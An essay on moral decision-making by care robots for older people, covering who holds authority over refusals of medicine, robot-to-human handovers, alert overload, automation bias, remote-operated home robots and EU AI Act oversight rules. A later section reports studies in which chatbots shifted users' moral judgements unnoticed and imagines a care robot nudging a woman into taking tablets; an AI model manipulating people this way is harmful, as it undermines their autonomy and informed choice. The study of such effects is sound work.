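Designers who leave moral decisions to "a person" still have to settle which person, because several people could claim the decision. When a woman refuses her evening tablet, she has already made a decision. Her nurse may want to press her to take it, and her daughter may want to hear about the refusal. The company that owns the robot may have a policy on refusals, and the operator who receives the alert may never have met her.

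### Five rival claims

A person has authority over a decision if others ought to accept her choice even when they would have chosen differently. Knowledge alone does not give anyone authority. A pharmacist may understand a woman's heart drug better than she does, but he has no right to make her swallow it. Interests can also distort the judgement of someone who has both authority and knowledge.

| Person | Source of authority | What they know best | Interests that could distort the decision |
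|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | Her body and her home | Why she is refusing and what she values | Fear of being a burden |
| Her nurse | The woman's consent to care, professional duty | The drug and the woman's usual health | Avoiding blame, finishing the round |
| Her daughter | Whatever her mother has agreed to | Her mother's history and habits | Her own peace of mind |
| The robot's owner | Property and the terms of any loan | What the robot can do, if the owner is a care company | Cost and liability |
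| A remote operator | Delegation by the care service | What the screen shows | Closing the alert quickly |

One person can have several of these claims, for example if the woman owns the robot or her daughter is her main carer. *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey* (Bedaf, Draper and colleagues, 2016) quotes a French carer on how the interests diverge. The family "wants to be reassured", the carer said, while care workers want to keep the patient safe, which the patient may not want.

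The operator has the weakest claim to decide. Her authority comes from the care service, which has no authority over whether a competent adult takes a tablet. After a handover, the operator's job is therefore to find out what is happening and offer help, but she has no right to overrule the woman.

### The case for the older person

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, make the fullest case for leaving control with the person in care. They were working on ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a mobile robot called Care-O-bot as a companion for frail older people living alone. They propose six values for the robot's design: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. Autonomy means setting your own goals and choosing how to pursue them. Independence means being able to carry out those choices without other people's permission,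 help or money. Someone who needs help with everything can therefore still be autonomous. When the values conflict, Sorell and Draper would normally put autonomy first, even ahead of safety.

Their argument starts from how people treat other adults. Adults may run their own lives, which includes making mistakes and taking the consequences. Anyone who wants to treat older adults differently has to show that age has made them less able to decide. Frailty and forgetfulness do not show this, since nobody thinks they disqualify a younger person. A middle-aged man who relies on his daughter for meals and laundry still has the right to choose his own friends.

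Sorell and Draper apply this to untaken tablets. They suggest that a sensor could alert the older person instead of a remote carer, so that the older person remains free to take the tablets or not. The Andersons' Nao robot, by contrast, e-mails an overseer when the stakes are high enough. Sorell and Draper also think that someone who would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame should be able to switch off a robot's prompts to use it.

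Sorell and Draper consider the objection that this is unfair to carers. A daughter who has to drive over after every fall shares the burden of her mother's risks, so perhaps an older person's freedom to take risks should shrink as she comes to depend more on others. They reply that the users they have in mind are only moderately disabled, and that a carer who wants a veto has to justify it. This reply narrows their conclusion more than it answers the objection. The daughter's sacrifice gives her a claim to help decide how often she is on call, but it is much harder to see how it could give her a say over what her mother swallows.

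### Where that case runs out

The argument covers only people with capacity, meaning those who can understand and weigh the decision. Like Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, Sorell and Draper would not let a robot drop a user from a balcony at her request, because the robot could not normally tell whether she had thought the request through. A robot also cannot tell a user's considered refusal of a heart tablet from a symptom of a stroke. This is a good reason to call a nurse, who first has to find out whether the user understands what she is refusing. If the user does understand, the decision remains hers.

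Sending a nurse to test an older woman's capacity every time she skips a tablet would treat her as less than an adult, since nobody does this to a 45-year-old. The robot should have a particular reason to call a nurse, such as slurred speech or a drug that is dangerous to miss.

If the mother lacks capacity, someone else has to decide, but not solely on their own judgment. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) recommends working out the person's presumed wishes by consulting relatives, nurses and doctors. The daughter's role is then to report what her mother would want, and the profile in Misselhorn's moral avatar could be further evidence. Capacity also varies with the decision. Someone with dementia may be unable to weigh the risks of stopping a heart drug but still able to say that she wants to take her tablet after the news. The Austrian Bioethics Commission's *Robots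 in the Care of Older People* (2018) warns that prejudice about dementia leads others to take over even simple tasks that people with the condition could still manage.

Danger to others also limits the right to make one's own mistakes. The woman's refusal of a heart tablet endangers only her, but if she refused treatment for infectious tuberculosis, her visitors would share the risk. Even then, the robot need not hand every decision to an outsider. In Sorell and Draper's example of a flood at home, the robot may cut off the water, but it then asks the householder what to do next. The same approach would protect the neighbours downstairs and leave the remaining choices to the householder.

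Sorell and Draper are writing about people in their own homes. A nursing home needs common rules, for instance on smoking or on where a shared robot may go, but its authority to set them covers only what residents share. It does not extend to whether a competent resident takes her tablets. A resident also doesn't agree to everything the home's robots do just by moving in. The German Ethics Council wants people to learn about a facility's technology, the alternatives and the consequences of refusing it before they register. But the Bioethics Commission points out that refusing a robot is easier in a private household, and expects social pressure to grow once institutions use robots widely. If every nursing home nearby uses the same robot, a resident's signature is weak evidence that she wants it.

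### The machine as a moral proxy

An older person can lose control of a decision without anyone handing it over, because someone else has already chosen the robot's settings. *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots* (Millar, 2016) compares robots to moral proxies, the people who make ethical decisions in healthcare for patients who cannot make them. Millar treats a robot that settles a moral question for its user as a proxy too, though not as a person. Designers can then use the norms that bioethics has developed for proxies, as he also proposes in his dissertation, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making In Robotics*.

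One of those norms is a warning against paternalism, which means deciding for other people what is best for them. Well into the twentieth century, doctors commonly made decisions for their patients, even about the end of life. Medicine has since rejected that practice, and Millar sees little reason to let engineers revive it through their designs.

His starkest case is Jane, whose implanted defibrillator shocks her heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. It has saved her life twice. She is now dying of pancreatic cancer and wants it switched off, because a shock can feel like a horse's kick and she does not want to die that way. Her healthcare team has agreed not to try to restart her heart, but the physician in charge of the device refuses to deactivate it because he regards that as a kind of assisted suicide.

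Strictly, Jane does not need a proxy, since she can speak for herself and has done so. The comparison fits her case badly because the device acts on someone else's answer to a question she has already answered, which is also what is wrong with her situation. The case also shows a weakness in the demand to leave moral decisions to humans. A human made this decision and can explain it and answer for it, yet Jane may still die in the way she feared. The physician's conscience may be a reason for him not to switch off the device himself, but it is a poor reason to keep the device running if a colleague is willing to switch it off.

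### When a setting is wrongful

Millar accepts some paternalism. Once a patient in intensive care has consented to a course of treatment, a nurse may choose and adjust drugs within the usual standard of care without asking each time, but must ask again if the course of treatment changes. Millar is concerned with hard cases, in which each option is better in some respects and no further fact shows which is better overall. In those cases, the user's own values have to count.

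He works through the example of Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic who has broken her pelvis and an arm. She rents a care robot so that she can leave hospital early, and within a week she is asking it for more and more alcohol. The robot "cuts her off" when she passes a programmed limit. Millar lists four ways to design this feature:

1. Designers, experts or policymakers set the limit and tell Mia little about it.
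2. They set the limit but explain it to her in detail.
3. Mia sets the limit in consultation with experts.
4. Mia sets or overrides the limit by herself.

He considers the last two acceptable. A nurse visiting Mia at home would advise her to drink less but would not normally control her drinking, so the robot should not control it either. Mia might normally become too drunk to walk to the kitchen, so as a safeguard he would allow the robot to set her a task of similar difficulty and refuse another drink if she failed. The robot would then restore only the freedom that her injury took away.

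Millar treats Mia's drinking as her own choice, but this is harder to accept if she is addicted. She might tell the robot while sober to limit her drinks, and then demand more that evening. If the robot keeps to her limit, it is not imposing anyone else's values on her, provided that she can cancel the limit when she is sober again. A limit that her doctor set without asking her would impose someone else's values on her, even if the number of drinks were the same.

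His cases suggest a test for the evening tablet. A setting wrongs the woman if it settles a question that is mainly hers to answer, she is able to answer it, and she has not agreed to the setting and cannot change it. A limit of two reminders would pass if she knew about it and could change it. If a clinic locked the robot into reminding her every 15 minutes, that setting would fail, even if the clinic meant well. Even when she can change a setting, designers have some power over her because they decide which options she has. In *Robots in aged care*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that letting other people's design choices shape older people's options in this way fails to respect older people.

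### Whether ownership matters

Many people think a robot's owner has some right to decide what it does. The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, ran an online poll on this and published the results in Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015). The poll described two cases. Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic, depends on a robot to fetch things, and her doctor has advised her to stop drinking. Jack, who is 42 and severely obese, cannot move his right side after a stroke and asks his robot for junk food against his doctor's advice.

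The poll drew 325 responses. In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who thought a patient's own robot should always obey said it should never obey if it belonged to someone else. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should affect the robot's decision, respondents split evenly.

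These figures are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) invited readers to take part, so the respondents selected themselves and were probably more interested in robots than most people. The invitation also presented ownership as the issue, and the same people answered for both kinds of owner, which may have encouraged them to give different answers for each.

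The intuition is partly sound. A hospital that lends out a wheelchair may ask for it back, but it has no say in where the patient goes. It might refuse to let its robot carry alcohol, just as it might forbid its staff to buy any for patients. That rule is a minor inconvenience for someone who can walk to the shop, but Emma cannot fetch a drink herself, so for her it works as a ban. The owner has an even weaker claim over the evening tablet, because the woman wants the robot to stop, not to do something for her.

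Some people would rely on an agreement instead. Many of the older people whom Bedaf and colleagues consulted thought that anyone who accepts a robot should cooperate with it, and some family carers would give an uncooperative person's robot to someone else. Sorell and Draper also think that an agreement made when the robot arrives could settle how hard it may push someone to exercise. But they note that taking away a robot with several functions also removes its other help. One British carer imagined people signing away some of their privacy to have a robot instead of going into a care home, and someone facing that choice has little freedom to negotiate over reminders.

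### What older people and carers want

Bedaf and colleagues held 21 focus groups in the Netherlands, Britain and France with 55 older people, 30 informal carers and 37 professionals. The groups discussed the case of Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers. Her robot prompts her to walk, but she ignores it and tells the nurse that she is moving more. Most of the older participants wanted the user to stay in control even when she decides badly. One said, "if they say 'no' it should be 'no'". Informal carers agreed, except about people with cognitive impairments. Some professionals also wanted the robot to override the user's wishes when her safety was at stake.

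Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, report how the same focus groups responded to Marie and three other characters. One was Louis, whose family wants his robot to alert them when he falls, against his wishes. Participants usually put autonomy first, sometimes made an exception for safety, and preferred persuasion and compromise to either side getting its way. Their responses support Sorell and Draper's ranking of values, which they had not seen. However, Sorell and Draper coded much of the transcript material themselves, which makes this support less independent. Both papers also draw on the same focus groups, so they count as one body of evidence.

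Tobis, Piasek-Skupna and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, surveyed people in Poland who had just spent an hour or more with a robot. The 48 older adults agreed more strongly than the 53 professional carers that the older person should control the robot (4.6 against 4.2 out of 5), that the robot may tell a relative or carer about the person's behaviour or health problems (4.7 against 4.4), and that it should later switch itself back on if its owner has switched it off (4.6 against 4.2).

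A person can therefore want control and still want others to know. Sorell and Draper's rule against reporting without permission might make little difference in practice, because many people would give permission. The robot would still have to ask, since the survey did not specify whether the person had agreed to the report. The differences the survey found were small, the researchers recruited whoever was available, and some of the carers were still students.

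### Two national ethics bodies

The German Ethics Council gives the clearest ranking of the claims. It recommends that carers and the person in care decide together whether and how far to use a robot, with the person in care having the final say. It also says it should always be clear which people or institutions are responsible for the robot's proper use. The Council is mainly discussing whether to bring a robot into someone's care, not what the robot should do when that person refuses a tablet. But if they have the final say on using the robot, it would be odd for them not to have it on what the robot does about their medicine.

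The Bioethics Commission recommends designing robots as "tandems" with a human caregiver, making them easy for users and caregivers to control, and giving people a way to refuse a robot's help. It does not say whether the user or the caregiver should decide when they disagree. Its discussion of a robot that stops someone from pouring a third glass of wine comes closer to an answer, since the Commission considers it crucial whether the person agreed to the restriction and can change it. The Commission adds that people can see and understand what a domineering nurse is doing, whereas a robot's settings restrict them without their knowledge.

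Both opinions predate care robots that run on language models. The German Ethics Council thought it unlikely that robots able to talk and do a wide range of tasks would reach everyday care in the foreseeable future. The Bioethics Commission's concern about "decisional privacy", the freedom to make decisions without unwanted or indirect interference, is more pressing with fluent robots. The Commission also mentions nudging, which steers people through small prompts. A robot that records which of its arguments worked last week could talk the woman into taking her tablet every evening, and its records would still show that she had decided for herself each time.

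## Whether the person really decides

Suppose the woman and her nurse have agreed that the woman decides whether to take her tablet and the nurse decides whether a refusal calls for a conversation or a visit. Both still depend on the robot to bring the nurse in at the right moment, tell her what she needs to know and then do as she says. If it does any of this badly, the nurse may decide nothing, or may base her decision on a false account of the situation.

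### A handover step by step

When the woman says "not tonight" at eight o'clock, a complete handover has five steps:

1. The robot notices that her answer raises a moral question.
2. It stops what it is doing, in a way that does no harm while the question is open.
3. It informs a person who can decide.
4. It waits for the answer.
5. It acts on the answer.

The robot can fail to notice because it mishears. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) points out that homes can be noisy, which makes speech recognition less reliable. With the television on, a robot might hear "tonight" but miss "not".

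A robot cannot always stop safely by standing still, for example when it is halfway through helping someone out of a chair. How it stops also matters in the case of the tablet. If the robot waits beside the woman with the tablet within reach, and she was right that she had already taken one, she may take a second. Moving the tablet away prevents that but makes it harder for her to change her mind.

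The message to the nurse can fail to arrive, or it can lack necessary information, like the alert with two buttons and no drug name. For lost connections, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that a robot keep its core functions working locally and make clear which services are delayed or unavailable. A care robot should therefore tell the woman when it cannot reach the nurse, because she may be able to call someone herself.

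Waiting for an answer is a bigger problem in a private home than in a care home. Care homes usually have staff on site, regular rounds and set procedures for passing on an alarm, while private homes often have long gaps between visits. The designer has to specify whether the robot reminds the woman again, lets the matter drop or calls an ambulance if nobody answers within, say, ten minutes, so the designer ends up making the decision.

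Finally, the robot can carry out the answer wrongly. By the time the nurse replies, the woman may already have taken the tablet or gone to bed. An instruction such as "try her again after the news" leaves the robot to work out what to do if she has fallen asleep. The robot should check that nothing has changed before it acts, and then tell the nurse what happened. Otherwise the nurse will assume that the problem has been resolved.

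### Recognising a moral question

Noticing a moral decision is the hardest of the five steps. A handover is meant to spare the robot from making moral decisions, but any robot that hands them over must first tell them apart from its other decisions, and that already takes some moral competence. If Scheutz is right that any ordinary situation can become morally charged, the robot must always be looking for moral decisions.

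A robot that refers moral decisions to people must first recognise them, which is a real difficulty but does not make the approach self-defeating. Recognising a moral question is easier than answering it, just as a receptionist at a doctor's surgery can tell that a caller needs a doctor without being able to diagnose anything. The robot can also err towards calling for help, since an unnecessary call takes only a few minutes of a nurse's time. In care, however, noticing the problem is often the hardest part. If a woman refuses help because she is dizzy, for example, it is fairly obvious what to do once someone has realised why she is refusing.

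One way to reduce how much the robot must recognise by itself is to give it a fixed list of cases. The robot calls the nurse whenever someone refuses a prescribed medicine, falls, mentions pain or asks it to keep a secret. The designer has then identified the morally important cases in advance, and an inspector can read the list. But the robot still has to detect when a listed case occurs, and the list covers only what the designer thought of. This list would not cover someone who takes every tablet without complaint because she has become frightened of the robot.

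Another way is to have the robot call a person whenever its confidence is low. This catches some unfamiliar situations that no list contains. But a robot's confidence mostly concerns facts. It may be sure that the woman is refusing, that the drug is for her heart and that this is the third missed dose, and whether to press her is still a moral question. It may also be wrongly certain that, for example, "not tonight" means "later". It will also often be unsure about things of no moral importance, such as which of two blue cups is hers.

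The designer can also require a person to be present at set points, as van Wynsberghe did with the wee-bot. For example, a nurse could join by video every evening at eight, whether or not anything is wrong. The robot does not have to recognise anything at that moment, and the nurse sees ordinary evenings, which, if Vallor is right, teach her to read difficult ones. This takes staff time and ensures a person is present only at the scheduled moments.

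A simpler safeguard is to let the woman call the nurse herself, with a button or a phrase that always works. She knows better than the robot when something matters to her. This safeguard fails when she is confused or too unwell to ask, so a sensible design would combine it with a short fixed list and a regular call.

### What the requests add up to

Even a robot that recognises moral questions fairly well can overwhelm the person who has to answer them. In an invented example, a care robot makes 200 choices a day, such as whether to speak, wait, remind or report, and two of them are moral. It flags 90 per cent of the moral choices and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the other 198. The person then gets about 12 requests a day, of which 1.8 concern moral choices and 9.9 are false alarms, so only 15 per cent are real. Most requests are false because ordinary choices are far more common than moral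 ones.

An operator with 20 such robots gets about 234 requests a day, and the robots fail to flag about four moral choices. If dismissing a false alarm takes one minute and discussing a real request takes ten, the operator needs a little over nine hours, which is longer than a normal shift.

The designer can make the robots more or less cautious, and could also hope for robots that are better at telling the two kinds of choice apart. For 20 robots, the results would look like this:

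| Robots | Moral choices flagged | Other choices flagged | Requests a day | Share that are real | Moral choices missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 90% | 5% | 234 | 15% | 4 |
| More cautious | 99% | 20% | 832 | 5% | 0.4 |
| Less cautious | 70% | 1% | 68 | 41% | 12 |
| Better at recognition | 99% | 1% | 79 | 50% | 0.4 |

Making the robots more or less cautious only trades one problem for the other. The more cautious robots miss almost no moral choices but send more requests than one person could read carefully, and the less cautious ones leave 12 moral choices a day to a machine that has not recognized them as moral. Only better recognition reduces both the misses and the requests. Designers who want to leave moral decisions to people can therefore use part of what machine ethicists are trying to build.

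A nurse who called all 20 homes for five minutes each at tablet time would spend 100 minutes a day on calls. For a predictable event such as the evening tablet, routine calls may take less staff time than using robots that guess when to ask, but they would not help during the rest of the day.

A care service could also check its robots' records for choices they missed. In the original example, the four missed choices are among 3,766 that the robots did not flag, so a nurse reading records at random would read about 940 for each one she found. She would do better to read every record in which someone said no.

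Too many false alarms also change how people treat real ones. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that staff may disable even a capable system if its alerts add to their mental load or disrupt their work. They recommend judging such systems by false alarms per day and effects on staff workload as well as by accuracy. If an operator leaves the system on but gets used to dismissing requests, and wrongly closes one real request in ten, 3.6 more moral choices a day go without a proper decision, almost as many as the robots miss.

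### Following the machine's suggestion

A robot's message may also contain a suggestion, such as "remind again in 30 minutes". People tend to accept such suggestions without checking them enough, which psychologists call automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into commission errors, in which someone follows wrong advice despite having information against it, and omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the machine did not prompt them. In a handover, a nurse can make the first kind by approving a reminder for a woman who needs a doctor, and the second by assuming that all is well in a home because its robot has sent no messages.

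Most of the evidence comes from medical diagnosis, where researchers can compare an answer with the truth. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

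The product did not exist, and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong almost a third of the time, so these figures do not predict how often doctors make mistakes in practice. The order of the experiment is still relevant to care, because a robot also builds up credibility first. A nurse who has agreed with its suggestions on fifty quiet evenings has good reason to expect the next suggestion to be right.

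Larger studies support this. *From model failure to system harm* reports a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were right far more often when the AI's advice was correct, but less often than with no advice when it was incorrect. It also reports that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check. Both findings apply to a remote operator who is not a nurse and cannot speak to the woman.

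A robot's explanation of its suggestion helps a nurse judge the reasoning only if the nurse can compare it with something else. In the study of 457 clinicians, image-based explanations did not significantly protect people from wrong advice, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in such advice. If the robot says the woman is refusing because she is tired, that explanation is merely persuasive unless the nurse can ask her whether it is true.

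Unlike a diagnosis, which has a correct answer, a decision about whether to press a reluctant patient may have several defensible ones. People could therefore defer to the machine less, because they have moral views of their own, or more, because nothing will prove it wrong.

### Deferring to AI on moral questions

Many people are happy for a machine to contribute to a moral decision. They tend to distrust its moral advice, but the advice can influence them even when they know it comes from a machine. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, found that people also underestimated how much ChatGPT's advice had swayed them. The advice was inconsistent, so their decisions depended partly on which answer they happened to get.

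*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925people in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's did, with some exceptions, particularly for decisions based on negative emotions. People with a stronger fear of making a wrong decision were more likely to follow advice from either source, and this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI. An operator who worries about blame might therefore follow a robot's suggestion even if she has little trust in robots.

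An experiment published in June 2026 compared the influence of a machine with that of a group. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's classic method, in which participants hear other people's answers before they give their own. They divided 165 people into four groups, who all answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several:

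- A control group answered without hearing anyone else.
- The second group joined a video call with six people who secretly worked for the researchers and all gave the same answer.
- The third group heard a synthetic voice, which they believed was an AI, give a brief answer.
- The fourth group heard the same kind of voice give an answer and one or two sentences of moral reasoning.

In 12 of the dilemmas, the voice or the six people chose an answer that went against usual moral norms. The researchers scored how far participants conformed, with lower scores meaning more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The AI without reasons had clearly less influence than either of the others (Cohen's *d* of about 0.8 in both comparisons). The difference between the human majority and the AI with reasons could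 be due to chance (*d* = 0.22), but the groups of about 40 people were too small to show that the two were equally strong.

Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the group with the human majority, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 per cent in the group that heard the AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the majority changed what people said, while the AI changed what they thought. They may be right, but nobody asked participants for their views before they heard the voice, and people have less reason to hide their real opinion from a machine than from six strangers. The study also had no group in which people gave reasons, so it does not show whether the AI or its reasons persuaded participants. The "AI" was a set of recordings chosen to contradict common moral views, which would be unusual in a product.

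For a handover, the interviews afterwards are perhaps more troubling than the scores. One participant who had heard the AI's reasons called them something of a hint, but added, "I felt that the authorship was mine". A nurse could just as sincerely tell a family that she had made the decision herself, and neither she nor the family would know how much of it came from the robot.

The influence can also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement. Their judgements moved in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and had moved further two weeks later. Discussions with a neutral chatbot had no such effect. Participants did not notice the attempt to persuade and found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.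 The study was small, and its chatbot was set up to persuade, but a care company that wanted fewer missed doses could give its robot similar instructions. The woman talks to the robot every day, so she would be more exposed to its influence than the nurse.

### Whether advice is already part of the decision

A machine that only advises still shapes the decision, even without making a recommendation. For example, a robot could report the same evening to a nurse as "Second refusal of heart medication" or as "Calm, well oriented, does not want her tablet", and both could be true. A nurse who reads the first message will probably press the patient harder to take the tablet. The robot, or whoever designed its messages, also influences the nurse by selecting which facts to send, in what order and how soon.

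The robot's influence alone does not make the nurse's decision any less hers. Colleagues influence one another too, and a good suggestion can remind a tired nurse of something she would have missed. The influence is a problem when she cannot discover that the robot is wrong. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent work arguing that, for oversight, a clinician must be present and have the knowledge to judge the case, the mental space to think about it, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to step in. An operator with more than two hundred requests a day lacks the mental space, whatever her qualifications.

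Designers can reduce the robot's influence by changing what the nurse sees and when. The robot could connect the nurse to the woman first and show its suggestion only after the nurse has recorded her own view. It could quote the woman instead of labelling what she said a refusal. Or it could leave out the suggestion, at least in some cases. *From model failure to system harm* mentions a method that reduces automation bias by selectively withholding an AI's recommendations. All of these take more of the nurse's time per case, so she will have time for them only if the robot sends fewer false requests.

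A care service could also test its nurses' independence by occasionally giving them realistic practice cases in which the robot's suggestion is wrong, and seeing how many they correct. If nearly all the nurses follow a bad suggestion, the robot is making the decisions and the nurses are only signing them off, which is how moral crumple zones arise.

### Home robots with remote staff

Companies have begun to sell home robots that depend on remote operators, though for housework and not for care. The best known is NEO, a humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X. Mielnik (2026) reported in July, in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, that 1X expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month, and that operators would control it at first because it could not yet work fully autonomously.

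Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) quotes 1X's description of its robot NEO, which says that NEO works autonomously by default and that its owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through any chore it doesn't know. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried the robot in October 2025, an operator with a virtual-reality headset controlled most of what it did. Videos from such sessions also serve as training data, so that the robot needs less help later.

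While operators are connected, they see through NEO's cameras and hear through its microphones, as BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* describes. Their job is to decide how to carry out a chore. The owner decides when they may connect, lists difficult tasks for them and can declare parts of the home off limits, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. This gives the owner a good deal of control, but it differs from a handover because operators connect by appointment and a moral question can come up at any time. A woman could book an operator for her eight o'clock tablet, but she could not know to book one for ten, when she begins to feel ill. An operator who connects to fold the laundry and finds her crying also has a moral decision to make, even though the appointment was only for a chore.

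The privacy settings also make it harder for an operator to judge well. Road to VR reports that NEO may be able to blur people in the operator's view. That would suit someone who wants a stranger to clean her kitchen, but a nurse who sees only a blurred figure will not notice that a woman is gripping her chair. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes privacy as a sliding scale on which the robot works better the more data its owner shares. In care, people often least want to be seen when an operator most needs a clear picture, such as after a fall in the bathroom. A person could agree in advance to let the robot lift the blur for a nurse in an emergency, and the robot could show clearly when the blur is off.

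Other people may also want to use the operator's view. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a Reddit user who feared that police with a warrant could have an operator search a home through the robot while its owner was out. The user conceded that this would not be legal, but someone considering such a robot may reasonably ask who else could direct its remote operators.

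The Robot Report argues that 1X should embrace remote operation, with workers steering its robots in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities from miles away. It also says the company should make clear when a person is in control and protect operators' anonymity. Anonymity may be fair for an operator who is vacuuming, but in care it would undermine one of the main reasons for involving a person. Someone receiving care cannot complain about an operator they cannot identify, or ask for the one who listened to them last time. They would at least need a name or number that the care service could trace.

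Steering a robot also takes far more staff time than answering its questions. In an eight-hour shift, one operator with 20 robots could steer each of them for 24 minutes. If two people need help at once, one has to wait. This ratio is workable only if the robots do nearly everything alone, and they are not yet reliable enough for that in unfamiliar homes. According to Token Runner, the American company Figure reported in September 2026 that a robot running its newest AI model succeeded in 56 per cent of attempts across 30 homes that were new to it. Without the model's initial training on human video, the robot succeeded in only 9 per cent. Figure counts an attempt as a failure if a person has to intervene for safety.

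For now, many of these robots' requests to an operator would be about physical problems such as a stuck drawer. If the same operator also handles refusals of medicine, she will probably see a robot stuck in a doorway as more urgent than a woman who refuses her medicine and says she is fine. A care service would do better to send moral questions to a nurse and physical problems to someone else.

### What the law requires

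The European Union has a law on human oversight, Article 14 of its AI Act, though the obligation has not yet taken effect. It applies to AI systems that the act classes as high-risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

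- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 would rule out some bad designs, such as the one that gives the nurse two buttons but not the drug's name, because she could hardly monitor the robot or interpret its output. But it does not require a person to make each moral decision, or a robot to recognise such decisions and refer them to a person. A robot that handles every refusal alone could comply if a nurse can follow what it does and stop it. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. This arguably limits how many robots one operator may supervise, but the article gives no number.

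The act's provision on automation bias is too weak, because knowing about a bias doesn't remove it. The people in Krügel and colleagues' experiment were influenced even though they knew who was advising them. The act is stricter about remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by features such as their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the act requires nothing similar for decisions about patients.

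Whether Article 14 covers a care robot depends on what kind of product it is. It probably covers a robot that counts as a medical device if an independent body has to assess the device before sale. The consultancy Emergo by UL expects most AI devices of that kind to be high-risk. Article 14 no longer applies directly to a robot that is legally only a machine, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026. Instead, the European Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the separate rules on machinery, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

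Many care robots will be hard to classify. *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, discusses the same problem for surgical robots. It suggests that AI that moves an arm or avoids collisions may belong to the machinery, while AI that supports clinical decisions more probably belongs to the medical device. By that reasoning, the software that steers a care robot around furniture and the software that decides whether to report a refused heart tablet could fall under different rules. A manufacturer might call the reminders a convenience, and the amended act excludes AI used only for user assistance or convenience from its definition of a safety component. But the exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger someone's health, and failing to report a missed heart tablet might well do so.

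A robot could also be high-risk because of one of its functions. The act separately lists sensitive uses, including emotion recognition, so a robot that reads the woman's face for signs of distress might qualify even if it is neither a medical device nor a dangerous machine.

The high-risk rules, including Article 14, apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list. For medical devices and other regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, as the law firm Cooley explains. According to the regulation, the reason for the delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Robots already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private care company could therefore keep using a model it bought in 2027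 without meeting Article 14. If the manufacturer later replaced the software that determines what counts as a refusal, regulators would have to judge whether that was a significant change in design.
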